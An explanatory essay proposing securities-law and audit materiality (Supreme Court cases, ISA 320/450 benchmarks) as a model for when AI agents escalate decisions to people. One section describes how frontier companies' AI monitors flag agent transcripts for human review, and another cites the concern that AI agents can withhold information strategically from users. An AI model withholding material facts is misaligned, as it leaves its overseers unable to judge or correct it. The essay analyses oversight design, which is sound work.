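# Materiality in securities law and auditing as a model for when AI should refer decisions to people

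## What materiality decides, and what an escalation threshold is

Materiality is the test that companies, auditors and courts use to decide which facts a report must disclose and which errors its preparer must correct. The test is whether the fact or error is important enough to the people who will rely on the report. Most writing on the subject is about company accounts read by investors.

An escalation threshold is a more general concept than materiality. To escalate is to pass a decision, or news of a problem, to someone with more authority, and the threshold is the criterion that separates what one must escalate from what one may settle alone. A bank clerk who may approve small loans but must send large ones to a manager works under an escalation threshold. So do a growing number of AI systems that can spend money, send messages and change files without anyone watching each step. The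 people who set thresholds for those systems have little experience to go on, whereas accountants and securities lawyers have argued for decades about what is important enough to pass on.

### Who reports to whom in a public company

Shareholders own a public company, but almost none of them ever see its books, so they rely on the company's management and an outside auditor. *All About Auditors* (2002), a short guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates the securities markets, describes how this works. Management prepares the financial statements under a common set of accounting standards. The auditor, an accountant independent of the company, then examines them by inspecting books and records, watching how staff do things, asking questions and seeking confirmations. The auditor then writes an opinion on whether the statements are fair and comply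 with the accounting standards "in all material respects". Because of that phrase, an auditor who signs the opinion does not vouch for every figure. An auditor who cannot reach that conclusion must either get the company to change the statements or decline to issue the standard report.

The audit committee, a group of directors from the company's board, sits above both management and the auditor. The Center for Audit Quality (2021), a US audit-industry group, describes external auditors as overseen by these committees and regulated by the SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress set up the PCAOB to oversee the audits of public companies, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin*. Management must prepare the figures, certify them, maintain internal controls (the routines by which a company catches its own mistakes) and periodically assess whether those controls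 work. Munter (2021), in *The Importance of High Quality Independent Audits and Effective Audit Committee Oversight*, a statement on the SEC's website, calls auditors, management and audit committees "gatekeepers" with shared responsibilities to investors.

Companies file their finished accounts with the SEC every quarter and every year, and investors read them there. The SEC has proposed letting companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), this change would do less good and more harm than the agency expects.

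Suppose a supermarket chain makes $200 million a year in profit. A store manager notices that the shop has paid twice for a $60 crate of oranges, gets the money back and tells nobody. The regional office finds an $80,000 electricity bill in the wrong month's accounts and moves it without telling the finance chief. The auditor finds a $300,000 error in a lease calculation and raises it with the accounting staff. Then a stock count shows that $30 million of goods on the books do not exist, a loss equal to 15% of the year's profit. The finance chief, the auditor and the audit committee all have to be told, and so do the investors if the company has already published the wrong figure.

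People at every step were right to hold something back. If everyone had passed on everything, the audit committee would have received thousands of items about oranges and electricity, with the missing stock as one line among them. Materiality is the filter applied at the last steps of this process. It is always relative to a reader, so $30 million that matters greatly to the supermarket's shareholders might be a rounding difference to an oil company's. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, but a far smaller sum can be material if the chief executive stole it.

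### Acting, asking and referring

An AI agent is software, usually running on a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal as well as answering questions. At any point it has roughly three options. It can act on its own judgment, stop and ask its user (the person who set the task), or refer the matter past the user to a reviewer with a wider remit, such as a security officer, or to a collective body, such as a committee or a board. Asking the user is the mildest kind of escalation. Referring past the user makes sense when the user lacks the authority to decide, when the decision mainly affects other people, or when the user's own conduct is the problem.

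*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that places routine reorders alone. When a supplier offers a multi-year exclusive contract that exceeds the agent's limit, the surrounding software intercepts the agent's recommendation and sends it to the procurement director, along with the proposed terms, supporting evidence and the policy that triggered the referral. The director approves, rejects or changes the deal. If, over a quarter, the agent's negotiations keep coming close to disclosing confidential matters, the software can lower the amount the agent can commit without approval.

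Agents do too much work for people to review all of it, so some filter is necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. People at the companies that build the most advanced models already read only a small share of what agents do. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which draws on the companies' voluntary reports, Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those flagged. OpenAI's reporting implies that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions were escalated for review. At that scale,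 the criterion for escalation almost entirely determines what people see.

### The two errors

With any threshold, the agent can keep a matter it should have passed on (a miss) or pass on one it could have settled (a false alarm). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so where to set it depends on how serious each kind is.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) works this out for the simplest case. An agent has made a prediction that it believes is right with probability *p*. Passing the decision to a person always costs some labour, *L*. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and a larger amount, *W*, if it is wrong, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *W*. The agent should escalate when that exceeds *L*, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *L*/*W*. Suppose a check takes $50 of the director's time. If a wrong order costs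 $200, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75% sure. If a wrong order costs $2,500, it should be at least 98% sure.

The formula depends on the agent's estimate of *p*. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points and uses the 75% threshold will act whenever its true accuracy is above 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions for which there were records of human choices, such as loan applications and hotel bookings that guests might cancel. Each model made a prediction, with a hint about how accurate predictions of that kind tend to be, and then chose whether to act on it or hand it over. The accuracy at which a model handed over half its cases ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same developer, and was higher still for three others. The models weren't told how serious a mistake would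 be, so none of these figures is wrong in itself. But a business that switched from one of these GPT-5 models to the other would drastically change its escalation policy without deciding to. The models also tended to overestimate their accuracy, doing so in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

These models were small or mid-sized by the standards of late 2026, and the problem was fairly easy to fix, up to a point. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, one of them applied the threshold almost perfectly, even on a kind of decision it had not met in training. When the researchers removed the hint about accuracy, its score fell to about 84% because it made up accuracy figures for the calculation. So a model can learn to follow a stated threshold, but knowing its own chance of error is harder.

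There are two simplifications in the model that matter for anyone who wants to use it. It counts the person's answer as correct by definition, and it holds the cost of a referral constant. Real reviewers get tired. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the dilemma from the software designer's side: too few approval prompts allow irreversible damage, and too many produce users who click "approve" by reflex. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) takes this further with measurements on coding agents. Each referral uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so the policy for referring things changes the quality of the review, and safety peaked at a rate of escalation below "escalate everything". Past that point a more cautious agent was a less safe one. False alarms, in other words, cause misses. (The supermarket's audit committee would have the same trouble with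 the oranges.)

### Rules and judgment

A threshold can be a bright-line rule, meaning a trigger fixed in advance that anyone can apply without weighing the circumstances. US companies must follow many such rules. For example, according to the SEC guide, a company that hires a new auditor must announce the change on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for news between regular reports. This applies even if the change was innocent.

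The alternative is a judgment standard, which people apply case by case, considering all the circumstances. Materiality is an example. In a speech covered by Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*, SEC chair Paul Atkins restated the test as whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would think the information important when deciding about an investment. No list of events could replace that test, and two honest people can apply it and reach different answers.

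Designers of AI agents combine bright lines with judgment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample rule under which an agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The spending limit is a bright line. The confidence level is also a number, but applying it takes judgment because the agent has to estimate its own chance of success.

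The sample rule covers only the agent's own actions, so it leaves out what materiality is about, which is how important information is to the person who would receive it. For example, an agent reconciling invoices might notice that a supplier shares a bank account with an employee. If the agent is confident of the match and has nothing irreversible to do and no money to spend, none of the rule's three conditions is met, even though almost any employer would want to know about the shared account.

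### The question the two fields share

Securities law and the design of AI agents both need a rule for which matters an agent should bring to overseers who know less than it does. (Lawyers and economists use "agent" for anyone who acts on another's behalf, and "principal" for the person they act for.) In both cases, the overseers cannot check the agent's choices without the information it held back.

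The nearest published treatment comes from the law of agency, which governs relationships between agents and principals generally. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points to a duty in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of that law. An agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would wish to have them or they are "material to the agent's duties". The agent bears the burden of showing that the disclosure was sufficient. Kolt thinks it reasonable to require AI agents to disclose material information to their users, but notes that nobody can yet say reliably what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", and that such agents can withhold information strategically. When a finance chief conceals missing stock, by contrast, emails and colleagues' testimony can provide evidence of what the chief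 knew.

Other authors have applied parts of the financial model to AI for different purposes. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) applies "material misstatement" from financial auditing to the evidence that a company submits when an outsider audits its algorithm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares the safety documents that AI developers publish with financial statements, and their safety measures with internal controls. It also draws warnings from accounting scandals such as the one at Enron, which paid its auditor about as much for consulting as for the audit. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want materiality to determine what companies tell investors about their use of AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) tested how that works at present by comparing 1,901 AI incidents with company filings. The filings covered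 two-thirds of system failures but only 2% of harms to social systems, which suggests that a materiality test designed for investors mainly identifies risks that cost investors money. *Acting with AI* (2026) borrows instead from accident law, proposing a "Reasonable Agent" standard that software would meet through features such as spending caps and explicit approvals.

None of these works uses materiality from securities law and auditing to determine when an AI system should refer a decision to someone else, and no other published work appears to do so. The comparison is therefore a proposal. An obvious reason to doubt it is that materiality mostly governs what people must be told about things that have already happened, while an AI agent often has to decide whether to refer a decision before it acts, when a referral could still prevent the harm but will certainly cause a delay. Whether the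 parts of the materiality test still work in that setting depends first on how well they work in securities law and auditing.

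## The reasonable investor test in court

The test that Paul Atkins restated in his speech dates from 1976, when the Supreme Court settled its wording in a dispute over a takeover. US courts had disagreed about how important a fact had to be before a company broke the law by leaving it out. Companies have since asked the Court for a test that is easier to apply, and it has refused.

### From "might" to "would"

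In February 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family, and soon five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees. That October TSC's board approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National and close TSC down. The National nominees who attended abstained. Shareholders had to vote on the plan, so the two companies sent them a proxy statement, a document asking for their votes and explaining the plan. An SEC rule forbids proxy statements that mislead by leaving out a material fact. The shareholders approved the sale, but one of them, Northway, sued, arguing that the statement had played down National's control over TSC and made the price look better than it was.

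The appeals court ruled for Northway on several omissions without a trial, treating as material every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for all eight justices who took part that this standard was too low. Almost any fact might matter to somebody, and managers afraid of large damages would bury shareholders in trivial information. Under the Court's new test, a missing fact counts as material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would have seemed important to a reasonable shareholder casting a vote.

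The Court also did not require Northway to show that the missing facts would have changed a reasonable shareholder's vote. It was enough that they would have played a part in the decision. Someone buying a house, for example, wants to know that the roof is thirty years old and takes it into account, but may well buy the house anyway.

The wording leaves courts to judge how important the fact has to be, and how sure they have to be that a reasonable shareholder would consider it that important. The Court gave no number for either. It did say that doubts about whether an omission was critical should be resolved in the shareholders' favour, because nobody can know for certain how a vote would have gone with better information, and management controls what goes into the statement.

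### The total mix

The Court then restated the test as requiring a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought the missing fact "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". The total mix is everything investors already have, so a fact's importance depends on what else they know. The exact figure of $30 million would add little if the supermarket chain with the missing stock had already announced a loss of about $28 million, but it would be major news if the chain had announced nothing.

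Northway complained that the proxy statement had not disclosed that National's president chaired TSC's board and that National's executive vice president chaired its executive committee. But the statement prominently disclosed that National owned 34% of TSC, that no one else held more than 10%, and that five TSC directors were National nominees, whose jobs at National it listed. Readers could already see from these facts that National had influence over TSC, and the Court thought reasonable people could disagree about whether the two chairmanships added anything important. The Court added that the omission would have been material beyond argument if the statement had also left out the stake and the nominees.

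The complaint about price was harder. Just before the statement went out, the National securities offered for each ordinary TSC share had a market value of $16.19, a 22% premium over the TSC share's price of $13.25. The package included warrants (rights to buy National shares later at a fixed price), which were trading at $5.25. The investment bank that had called the deal fair had valued the warrants at only $3.50, because the deal would create millions more of them, and the statement did not mention the lower valuation. The appeals court recalculated the premium using $3.50 and got 2%.

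National and TSC replied that TSC's share price had risen from $11.63 to $13.25 since the companies set the terms, probably because news of the generous offer had spread. Based on the earlier prices, with the warrants at $3.50, the premium was 14%. Whether the omission mattered therefore depended on which comparison a reasonable shareholder would have made, and the Court left that question for a trial.

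Materiality is normally decided at trial. It applies a legal standard to particular facts, and the Court thought a jury (or a judge sitting without one) was best placed to assess what a reasonable shareholder would infer from them. A judge may decide the question before trial only if an omission is so obviously important that reasonable minds cannot differ. The omissions Northway complained of did not meet that test, so the case went back to the lower courts about six and a half years after the vote.

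### Events that may never happen

In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the 1976 wording to Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. A shareholder vote concerns a definite proposal, but shares trade every day, and much of what traders want to know concerns events that may not happen. The Court therefore had to say how the wording applies to such events.

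Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. From September 1976 its officers and directors discussed a merger with a larger company, Combustion Engineering, in meetings and telephone calls. Basic issued three denials as its shares rose and trading grew heavy. In October 1977 its president told a newspaper that no merger negotiations were under way. In September 1978 the company told the New York Stock Exchange that it knew of no development that would explain the trading, and it repeated this to shareholders in November. In December its board accepted $46 a share. People who had sold after the first denial sued because they had sold too cheaply.

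The talks could have collapsed at any point, so the Court had to decide how to judge the materiality of an uncertain event. It adopted a formula from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, a 1968 appeals court decision about a mining company whose insiders bought shares after a promising drilling result and before the public heard of it. The formula balances the probability that the event will happen against its magnitude, meaning how much it would matter to the company as a whole. The same decision counted speculators among reasonable investors, as a speaker from the SEC reminded companies in 1972.

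Suppose a company has a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it 30% of its value, and a 90% chance of losing a customer who accounts for 1% of its value. Multiplying probability by size gives an expected loss of 3% for the lawsuit and 0.9% for the customer. A company that reported only what it expected to happen would disclose the loss of the customer and omit the lawsuit, even though the lawsuit's expected loss is more than three times as large.

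Courts do not multiply probability by magnitude. NYU Law's case summary, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, describes the test that way, but the Court spoke only of "balancing" the two and set no threshold for materiality. A jury would have nothing to compare the 3% with, and it would have to invent the 10% years later, knowing how the lawsuit ended. The product also omits information that investors care about. A 1% chance of bankruptcy and a certain loss of 1% give the same product, but someone with most of their savings in the company would not see them as equivalent.

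The Court listed factors to consider. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations bear on the probability of a merger. The size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price bear on its magnitude. No factor is necessary, and none short of closing the deal is enough by itself. The Court also approved Judge Henry Friendly's observation that a takeover is the most important event that can happen to a small company, because it ends the company's existence. Talks about a takeover can therefore become material earlier than talks about lesser deals, even though most such talks fail. The same talks can be material to the company that might be bought and immaterial to a buyer fifty times its size.

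Decisions the Court cited show roughly where the balance falls. One court had found negotiations material while the merger was still less than probable, because it promised a very large rise in earnings per share. Another had found an offer to negotiate immaterial because the target never acknowledged it and the offer had come to nothing two days later. The Court did not say which of these Basic's talks resembled. More than nine years after the merger, it sent the case back for the lower courts to decide.

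The Court accepted that trading by insiders can indicate that a fact is material, and this evidence requires no estimates. But the Court declined to apply a looser standard whenever insiders had profited, because whether they broke a duty is a separate issue from whether the fact was important.

### The merger rule the Court refused

Basic's directors had asked for a much simpler rule, the one used by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. That court treated merger talks as immaterial until the two companies had an agreement in principle on price and structure. Before then, a company could keep quiet about the talks, or even lie about them, without violating Rule 10b-5.

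There were serious arguments for the rule. Early talks usually fail, so news of them might make investors too optimistic. Buyers often insist on secrecy to avoid a bidding war, and a leak can kill a deal that would have made shareholders richer. Above all, the rule gave executives a clear test, whether the parties had agreed on price and structure, that they could apply the same afternoon the stock exchange asked about unusual trading.

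Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, rejected all three arguments. He said the first amounted to treating investors as "nitwits", a word he borrowed from an appeals court that had otherwise accepted the rule. Investors can understand that a merger may fall through if they are told so. Secrecy might be a good reason to delay an announcement, but it has no bearing on whether the information is important to someone about to sell. He agreed that a bright-line rule is more convenient to follow, but thought this did not excuse ignoring the purpose of the law. Any approach that lets a single fact always decide materiality must catch too much or too little. In 1977, an advisory committee had similarly told the SEC that certainty about materiality was an illusory goal and warned against reducing materiality to a numerical formula.

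The rejected rule also fit poorly with the probability and magnitude test. An agreement in principle marks the point at which a merger becomes fairly likely, but the rule took no account of the merger's size. Basic's directors did not dispute the balancing test in general but wanted an exception for mergers. They could not explain why their proposed rule reflected what investors care about.

The secrecy argument still has the most force. The Court answered that a company may stay silent or say "no comment". But if companies truthfully deny rumours when there are no talks, and decline to comment when there are, investors can infer from every "no comment" that talks are under way. The Court acknowledged the point and said that an exception for things that are bad for business was up to Congress. So the decision does harm companies somewhat, and some of the harm falls on the shareholders whose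 deals leak.

### The statistical rule the Court refused

The second request came from Matrixx Initiatives, a drug company that sold the cold remedy Zicam. According to The New York Times, its investors alleged that three medical professionals and researchers had told the company about more than ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using the product. The company was forecasting at the time that Zicam revenues would grow by 50% and then 80%, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the company asked for what Mondaq's *Supreme Court rejects statistical significance requirement in 10b-5 action* describes as a bright-line test, under which reports of side effects cannot be material unless they show a statistically significant link to the drug.

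Statistical significance is a conventional check on whether a pattern is too strong to be due to chance. It is useful for drugs because a company with millions of customers will hear about many illnesses that would have happened anyway. People who take a cold remedy, for example, have colds, which can themselves damage the sense of smell. Without some filter, a company would have to publish many complaints about problems its product didn't cause, and frightened patients and investors would react to coincidences.

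According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court determines materiality standard adverse event reports*, the Court's main answer was that doctors and regulators act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so reasonable investors sometimes will too. A drug can lose its customers or its approval well before anyone has proved that it does harm. The rule would also tend to miss rare effects. If a drug harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users will show no harm about 90% of the time, but the drug will harm about a hundred people in a million customers.

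The Court did agree with Matrixx that the mere existence of reports is not enough to make them material. Something more is needed, which can come from the reports' source, content and context. Ten anonymous complaints about headaches would probably fail that test, but reports from several medical professionals and researchers linking a company's leading product to the same unusual injury were enough to let the lawsuit continue. This standard is much harder to apply than a significance test.

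### Important facts that nobody has to disclose

Rule 10b-5 does not require companies to publish everything that is material. Paragraph (b) forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material facts needed to keep the company's own statements from being misleading. The ban on omissions therefore applies only when the company has made a statement.

The U.S. Supreme Court spelled out the consequence in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored oil and other liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule, known as IMO 2020, capping sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for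 No. 6 fuel oil was in decline. Its share price fell by about 41%, and Moab, an investor, sued.

After a fall like that, it would be hard to argue that investors did not care. Moab could also point to a specific disclosure duty in Item 303, an SEC regulation that requires companies to describe, in their regular reports, known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. The appeals court thought a breach of Item 303 was enough to support a fraud claim.

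All nine justices disagreed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor distinguished a pure omission, where someone says nothing on a subject, from a half-truth, where someone says something true but leaves out a fact that changes its meaning. In her example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission by keeping quiet and tells a half-truth by telling the parents "I had dessert". Rule 10b-5(b) covers only half-truths, because it refers to "statements made". Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 imposes liability for leaving required facts out of the registration statements that companies file before selling securities to the public. Neither Congress nor the SEC had written similar liability into Rule 10b-5(b), so the Court would not read it in.

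Moab argued that investors know Item 303 requires companies to list all known trends. If a report lists four, they will assume there is no fifth, so omitting a fifth is misleading. This seems right as a description of how people read official forms, but the Court rejected the argument because it would turn every breach of a disclosure rule into fraud and make the special wording of Section 11 redundant. Moab also warned that companies would get away with concealment. The Court answered that investors can still sue over half-truths and that the SEC can still enforce Item 303.

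The line between a pure omission and a half-truth remains hard to draw. The Court's plainest example of a pure omission was a company that never files the relevant part of its report, but most companies file something. The justices expressly declined to decide what counts as a "statement made" or when a statement becomes a half-truth, and a good lawyer can often find a sentence in a long report that the missing fact would have qualified.

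So materiality and the duty to speak are separate parts of the law. Materiality concerns how important a fact is, while the duty comes from sources such as Item 303, the rules on what must go into a registration statement, or the company's own decision to talk about a subject. Macquarie's storage figures may have been very important, but Rule 10b-5(b) didn't oblige the company to volunteer them. In *Basic*, the appeals court had held that even insignificant merger talks become material once a company denies having them. The Supreme Court rejected that too, because falsely denying a trivial fact doesn't make the fact important.

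This rule gives companies an uncomfortable incentive to say less. As Pink Sheet reported from the Matrixx ruling, companies can control what they have to disclose by controlling what they say. Matrixx got into trouble because it talked confidently about Zicam. With the same reports in its files, a company that had said less about its product would have had to disclose less to investors.

### How judges dismiss cases early

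If materiality is normally decided at trial, a company could face years of expense from any plausible complaint. Zabel and Benjamin, two lawyers at Akin Gump, warned in 2002 that accounting cases in which materiality was disputed would usually require extensive litigation. Judges have therefore developed grounds for dismissing weak cases on the written filings alone. They rely on the converse of what the Court said in 1976, reasoning that a jury is not needed when a fact is so obviously unimportant that reasonable minds cannot differ.

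One ground for finding a statement immaterial is that it is only vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery. A reasonable investor would not buy shares because the chief executive is "excited about the road ahead", so such remarks are immaterial even if the chief executive was privately pessimistic. Puffery can be hard to tell from bland statements of fact. Basic's statement that it was unaware of any present or pending developments reads like boilerplate, but it made a factual claim that sellers could reasonably have relied on.

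A second ground for finding an omission immaterial is that the fact was already public. This follows from the total mix test. *TSC* is a clear example, because the document that omitted the two chairmanships prominently disclosed the facts that filled the gap. *Macquarie* was less clear-cut. The sulphur cap was a public regulation, but Moab alleged that the company had concealed how much of its storage depended on the fuel the cap would affect. Knowing about the cap without knowing how much the company depended on that fuel would not have told an investor much.

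Courts disagree most about whether information is immaterial if the share price did not react to it. The Third Circuit has held that when information about a widely traded company comes out and the price does not move, the information was immaterial as a matter of law. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, has declined to make this a rule. The Third Circuit's rule relies on what real investors did, which is arguably better evidence of what they thought important than a judge's idea of a reasonable investor. The rule also fits with another part of *Basic*, which lets courts presume that investors relied on a false statement because the share price generally reflects public information. In *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court kept that presumption but allowed companies to rebut it early with evidence that the statement had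 not affected the price.

A successful denial leaves the share price where it was, so the price may not reveal that the lie mattered. The price may also move little when the truth comes out if the news has already leaked, and the Court noted in Basic's case that heavy trading just before merger announcements is the rule. Basic's own share price is hard to interpret. Justice Byron White, who dissented from the part of the decision on reliance, pointed out that the shares repeatedly hit record highs during the fourteen months of denials. This could mean that the denials were immaterial because the market ignored them, or equally that the merger talks were so material that people bought on the rumour alone.

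Critics object that grounds like these bring back the rules that the Supreme Court threw out. *“Firm-Specific” Information and the Federal Securities Laws* makes the same objection to courts that treat information as immaterial unless it is "firm specific", a term from financial economics for information about one company rather than the market in general. The article argues that these courts skip the question of whether a reasonable investor would have found the information important. Small percentages have also tempted judges to skip this question. In *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities*, a trial judge dismissed a claim because the revenue at issue was only 1.7% of the total. According to Akin Gump, the appeals court reinstated the claim in 2000 because management had allegedly shifted that revenue to preserve a run of more than fifty years of rising profits.

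The objection is stronger against some of these grounds than others. Asking whether a fact was already public is part of the test itself, and asking whether a remark was too vague to rely on nearly is, provided the judge considers who made the remark and what it was answering. The objection is strongest against the price rule, under which one fact settles every case. The Court condemned that approach when it rejected the Third Circuit's rule on mergers. The price rule also doesn't help the people who have to apply the test first, such as an executive deciding whether to mention a problem, because they can't know how the share price will react when the problem becomes public.

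## Numerical benchmarks in an audit and the factors that override them

The Supreme Court did not need a number because judges look at one disputed fact at a time, years after the event. Auditors need an amount of money to decide beforehand how much of a company's records to examine. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), later renumbered AS 2105, requires the auditor to express materiality for the financial statements as a whole "as a specified amount". It also adopts the Court's reasonable investor test. Auditors therefore use both a number and a judgment standard, which sometimes lead to different conclusions.

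Auditors in many other countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). ISA 320 covers setting materiality amounts, and ISA 450 covers evaluating the errors auditors find. New Zealand's current versions, the External Reporting Board's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 320* (2026) and *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 450* (2026), differ little from the international text. The US counterpart of ISA 450 is the PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010).

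Under ISA 320, an error is material if it "could reasonably be expected to influence" the economic decisions of the people who use the accounts. This wording sounds closer to the "might" that the Supreme Court rejected in 1976 than to the "substantial likelihood" it adopted, but auditors follow nearly the same steps under both sets of standards. The auditor thinks of users as a group and may assume they know something about business, read the accounts with reasonable care and understand that accounts are not exact to the last dollar.

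### Setting the amounts

Suppose a company that makes water pumps expects revenue of $600 million and a pre-tax profit of $80 million this year. Its auditor first chooses a base, the figure of which materiality will be a percentage. The base should be a figure that readers of the accounts pay attention to, usually pre-tax profit for a for-profit business. If a company is financed entirely by debt, readers may care more about its assets. If profit swings widely from year to year, revenue may be a steadier base. And if a factory fire cut the pump maker's profit to $10 million for one year, the auditor could use the profit of a normal year, since otherwise every error would look eight times as important.

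The auditor then chooses a percentage. ISA 320 gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organisation, but an auditor may go higher or lower. Five percent of the pump maker's $80 million pre-tax profit is $4 million, which becomes its overall materiality. One percent of its revenue would have given $6 million. The standards leave the choice of benchmark and percentage to professional judgment, and different auditors make different choices.

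Auditors design their tests around an amount lower than overall materiality, called performance materiality (tolerable misstatement in the US standards), because smaller errors can add up to a material one. Suppose overall materiality is $4 million, and one account contains an error of $3.5 million and another an error of $1 million. Tests designed to catch $4 million errors could miss both, and the financial statements would then be wrong by $4.5 million. If the auditor sets performance materiality at 75% of overall materiality, or $3 million, the tests will probably catch the larger error.

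They could still miss two errors of $2.5 million each. Performance materiality reduces aggregation risk, ISA 320's term for the chance that missed errors add up to a material amount, but cannot remove it. Neither set of standards fixes the percentage, so 75% is only an example. An auditor who found many errors in last year's accounts should leave more room for missed errors this year, perhaps by lowering performance materiality to $2 million.

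The auditor may also set in advance an amount below which errors are clearly trivial and need not be recorded. For the pump maker it might be $200,000, which is 5% of overall materiality. An error can be immaterial without being clearly trivial, as an error of $2 million may well be here. If there is any doubt about whether an error is clearly trivial, the auditor must record it.

Some items need their own, lower limits because much smaller amounts matter to readers. ISA 320's examples include executive pay, dealings with related parties (people or companies with close ties to the business) and research spending at a drug company. The pump maker's auditor might set a limit of $100,000 for executive pay and related-party dealings, a fortieth of the general limit.

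Auditors usually set these amounts before the year's results are known, and must change them if they learn something that would have led them to choose differently at the start. If the pump maker's profit turns out to be $50 million, overall materiality falls to $2.5 million. At the same proportions, performance materiality falls to $1.875 million and the trivial amount to $125,000. Errors of $3 million that the auditor was ready to leave alone are now material. The auditor also has to ask whether tests designed for the old amounts were thorough enough, and may have to do more testing.

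### From single errors to a total

Suppose the auditor finds a $40,000 freight bill recorded in the wrong month. The error is clearly trivial, so the auditor moves on. A $5 million error in one account is above overall materiality, so the company must correct it to get the standard opinion. The auditor also finds that the notes to the accounts omit a $150,000 payment to a consulting firm owned by the finance chief's husband. The payment is below the $200,000 threshold for trivial errors, but an error must also be trivial in its nature and circumstances, and the payment is above the limit for related-party dealings. The auditor has to record the omission and ask why nobody disclosed the payment.

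Most errors that matter to an audit fall between the trivial amount and overall materiality. The auditor keeps a list of them. Suppose the pump maker's list has five entries, all of which make its profit look higher than it was:

| Error | Effect on pre-tax profit |
|---|---|
| Supplier invoices missing from the accounts | +$350,000 |
| Stock overcounted | +$700,000 |
| Sales recorded before the pumps had shipped | +$900,000 |
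| Repairs recorded as new equipment | +$950,000 |
| Too little set aside for warranty repairs | +$1,300,000 |
| Total | +$4,200,000 |

Two of these figures are partly the auditor's own estimates. The auditor checked $10 million of the company's $50 million of stock and found that staff had overcounted it by $140,000. If the rest is like the sample, the total error is about $700,000, and the auditor must list this estimate, not just the $140,000 found. For warranties, the auditor concluded that any figure from $6 million to $8 million would be reasonable. The company had set aside $4.7 million, so the error is $1.3 million, the distance to the nearest reasonable figure. If the company had set aside $6 million, there would have been no error. But if every estimate were at the end of its range that made the company look better, the auditor would have to consider whether management was biased.

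Each error is less than half of performance materiality, and none would be material on its own. Together they are 5.25% of profit and exceed the $4 million limit, so the accounts are materially wrong.

The auditor has to report the list to management and, under ISA 450, ask it to correct every error, not just enough to bring the total below the limit. Suppose the company corrects only the warranty figure. The remaining errors come to $2.9 million, which is below $4 million but leaves only $1.1 million for undetected errors. As the total approaches materiality, the auditor must either do more testing or get the company to correct more. Neither standard gives a figure for "approaches". If the company refuses to correct the rest, the auditor must find out why and take the reasons into account. Separate rules cover what the audit committee must be told about the remaining errors.

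According to the PCAOB standard, a company shows a sign of bias if it corrects only the errors whose correction raises profit. Another sign is that management, when shown a list of errors, finds new adjustments that cancel them out. The pump maker's list is suspicious because all five errors are in the same direction, and honest mistakes would normally go in both directions.

Errors with opposite effects on profit don't always cancel out. Suppose the pump maker overstated both its revenue and its expenses by $60 million. Its profit would be exactly right, but an investor would think the company was selling 10% more pumps than it was. Under ISA 450, a material error in one figure will rarely be offset by an error in another. Auditors may sometimes net small errors within a single account, but only after considering whether there are others they haven't found.

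Errors below the trivial amount can still add up. Twenty errors of $190,000 would come to $3.8 million, and none would be on the list. The PCAOB says the auditor should set the amount low enough that the errors beneath it could not be material even in combination, which requires a guess about how many there are. Auditors also may not assume that an error is isolated, so it helps to look at its cause. If a clerk misread one invoice, there are probably no related errors, but if the invoicing software drops every bill that arrives on the last day of the month, the error the auditor found is one of many.

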